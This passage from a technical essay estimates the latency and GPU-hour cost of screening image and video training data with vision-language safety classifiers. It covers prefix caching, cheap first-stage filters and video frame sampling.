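| SafeVision-8B | 0.065 s, category only | 0.313 s, with explanation | 5 | 87,000 |
| SingGuard | 0.43 s, verdict and rule | 7.28 s, rule-by-rule reasoning | 17 | 2.0 million |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.119 s, no reasoning | 13.1 s, with reasoning | 111 | 3.6 million |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.089 s, no reasoning | 20.3 s, with reasoning | 227 | 5.6 million |

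The last ratio is especially rough because the 4B model's short-answer time varied between repeat runs by more than its average. The smaller Qwen model took longer to reason than the larger one, presumably because it wrote more.

If a developer needs only an unsafe score, the model can stop after its first token. PolicyShiftGuard's full answer is usually no more than five tokens, and the first indicates whether the model classifies the image as unsafe. On the same benchmark, PolicyShiftGuard took 164 milliseconds and its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, took 273. Song and colleagues attribute the difference to PolicyShiftGuard's shorter answers.

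A developer can also stop LlavaGuard as soon as it has generated the safety rating, which comes first in its JSON output. The category and rationale come afterwards, so they can't affect the rating. They are useful when a person reviews a flagged image, but generating them for the hundreds of millions of images that nobody will look at wastes computing time.

Xu and colleagues also shortened SafeVision's answers by adding each category name and each recurring piece of formatting to the model's vocabulary as a single token. This cut inference time by 18% and raised accuracy slightly.

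However, SafeVision's time of 0.065 seconds is for its label-only mode, in which the prompt asks only which category the image belongs to and includes no policy. This mode is fast partly because the model learned its categories in training, so to add a rule against weapons instructions, a developer would have to write a longer prompt or fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning for one fixed rule could save the same amount of time, since the rule would no longer have to be in the prompt.

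Reasoning about every image is hard to justify at these prices. SingGuard's slow mode reached an accuracy of 0.74 on changed rules, compared with 0.72 in fast mode, but took 17 times as much computing time. Its hybrid mode, which reasons only when the first verdict is uncertain, reached almost the same accuracy in 0.67 seconds per sample. If the confident cases took as long as in fast mode, about 4% of the samples went on to full reasoning. That share could be lower in a training set full of landscapes and food, or higher if an unfamiliar rule makes the model less confident. The developer can control it by changing the confidence threshold.

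### Prefix caching

The classifier checks every image against the same policy, so processing the policy text a billion times is wasteful. Prefix caching avoids some of this work. In most language models, the results computed for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so if two requests begin with exactly the same tokens, the software can store the results for those tokens and reuse them. It has to recompute everything from the first different token onward.

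The order of the prompt therefore affects how much GPU time a developer can save. If the policy comes first, the model can process it once and reuse the result for every image. In the estimates above, classifying a billion 560-pixel images with a 1,000-token policy takes 35,000 GPU-hours, and caching the policy reduces this to about 10,000. With a 200-token policy, caching reduces the time from 15,000 GPU-hours to 10,000. At 2,240 pixels, caching a short policy saves only about 3%, because nearly all the tokens belong to the image.

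When the image comes before the policy, as in ShieldGemma 2, requests about different images differ almost from the start, so the model has to process the policy again for each image. *ShieldGemma 2* recommends caching for a different case, where one image is checked against several policies. *SingGuard* describes a similar method that checks many rules in parallel while sharing the computation for the content.

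An image-first prompt can still suit a curator who splits the rule into the three factual questions suggested earlier, because the model processes the image once and then answers each question separately. The curator can save more by first asking whether the image explains a process and stopping if the answer is no. Most images in an ordinary collection would need only that question.

Moving the policy to the front of ShieldGemma 2's prompt would depart from the format Google used in fine-tuning. The model might still work well, but its scores could shift, and a threshold chosen for the old order might no longer be right. Developers should test both orders on the same validation images and compare recall and false positives. A developer who plans to fine-tune a model anyway can avoid the problem by putting the policy first in the training examples.

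### Comparison with captioning and training costs

Li, Tu and colleagues used a LLaVA VLM with 8 billion parameters to write new captions for about 1.3 billion web images in Recap-DataComp-1B, a public dataset released in 2024. The captions average around 50 words, so the model generated far more tokens per image than a yes-or-no filter would. By the same rough method as above, at about 700 total tokens per image, the job would take at least 26,000 A100-hours, and probably a good deal more because generating text uses a GPU less efficiently. A single filtering pass with a short answer should therefore be feasible for any group that can recaption its training data, as many developers of image models now do.

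How much compute the filter takes relative to training depends on the model the developer is training. Meta's model card for Llama 3.2 Vision 11B lists about 245,000 hours on H100 GPUs for training on images, using 6 billion image-text pairs. At 134 milliseconds per image, running ShieldGemma 2 over 6 billion images would take 223,000 A100-hours. If one H100 does the work of two or three A100s, that equals 74,000 to 112,000 H100-hours, or 30% to 46% of the compute used for image training.

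If the comparison includes the language model that Meta started from, which took another 1.46 million H100-hours, the computation added by the filter would fall to between 4% and 7% of the total. This is still well above the 0.83% that the text filter in *Deep Ignorance* used, though batching could close much of the gap. For the largest models, which take many times more computation to train, even an unbatched filter would add little to the total.

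These figures cover one pass. A developer who changes the rule after looking at the false alarms may have to pay for the whole run again.

### A cheap first filter

The biggest saving comes from not running the VLM on most of the collection. For this purpose, Xu and colleagues ran LAION-400M through a small classifier fine-tuned from SigLIP, an image encoder with about 440 million parameters.

A model of this size needs little computation. With each image split into about 700 patches, it takes around 4 milliseconds per image on an A100 running at half its peak speed, or 1,100 GPU-hours per billion images. One GPU can then process about 240 images per second, and reading and decompressing the files may become the bottleneck.

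Small classifiers were much slower in Xu and colleagues' own tests, taking between 0.033 and 0.562 seconds per image. Several were slower than SafeVision-8B in its label-only mode. They credit SafeVision's speed to its tokenizer changes and to VLM acceleration techniques. But an 8B model does far more arithmetic than these small classifiers, so the classifiers probably left the GPU idle for most of that time and should run much faster in large batches.

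The next table adds the first filter's 1,100 GPU-hours to the GPU-hours needed to run a second model on the images the first filter passes to it.

| Share sent to the second model | Total with PolicyShiftGuard-7B | Total with GuardReasoner-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, no first filter | 45,500 | 917,000 |
| 10% | 5,700 | 93,000 |
| 3% | 2,500 | 29,000 |
| 1% | 1,600 | 10,000 |

At 3%, the run with PolicyShiftGuard-7B would cost about $5,000. A model that reasons in writing also becomes affordable, and so do high-resolution crops.

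The first filter's threshold should be low, because a hazard it misses never reaches the second model. With PolicyShiftGuard-7B as the second model, sending it 10% of the images instead of 1% takes about 4,100 more GPU-hours, or about $8,200, which seems worth paying to miss fewer hazards.

If the first filter looks for weapons, it will discard parts diagrams that don't resemble a weapon. It would be safer to select technical drawings, pages of text, and scenes from workshops and laboratories, then use the VLM to check them for weapons content. Searching captions takes even less compute than running an image encoder, but it should only add candidates, not rule images out.

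### Video at one frame per second

An hour of video sampled at one frame per second contains 3,600 images. Since an hour also has 3,600 seconds, the time per frame in seconds equals the GPU-hours needed per hour of video. LlavaGuard-0.5B would need 0.075 GPU-hours, and PolicyShiftGuard-7B would need 0.164. A million hours of video would take 75,000 GPU-hours with LlavaGuard-0.5B, 164,000 with PolicyShiftGuard-7B and 3.3 million with GuardReasoner-VL-7B.

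Many of those frames are nearly identical, especially in lectures and workshop videos filmed with a fixed camera. Dropping nine frames out of ten would cut the cost almost tenfold. The comparison between frames has to be sensitive enough to keep a frame where a label or measurement appears briefly, even if the rest of the picture doesn't change.

A classifier that checks frames one at a time can also miss a procedure that is clear only from the sequence. One frame might show a person holding a metal part and the next might show the part in place. Putting ten frames into one prompt would let a suitable model see the order of the steps. If the groups don't overlap, the number of image tokens stays the same and the model processes the policy once per group instead of once per frame. Overlapping groups would catch steps that fall across a boundary, but putting each frame in two groups would double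 the number of image tokens.
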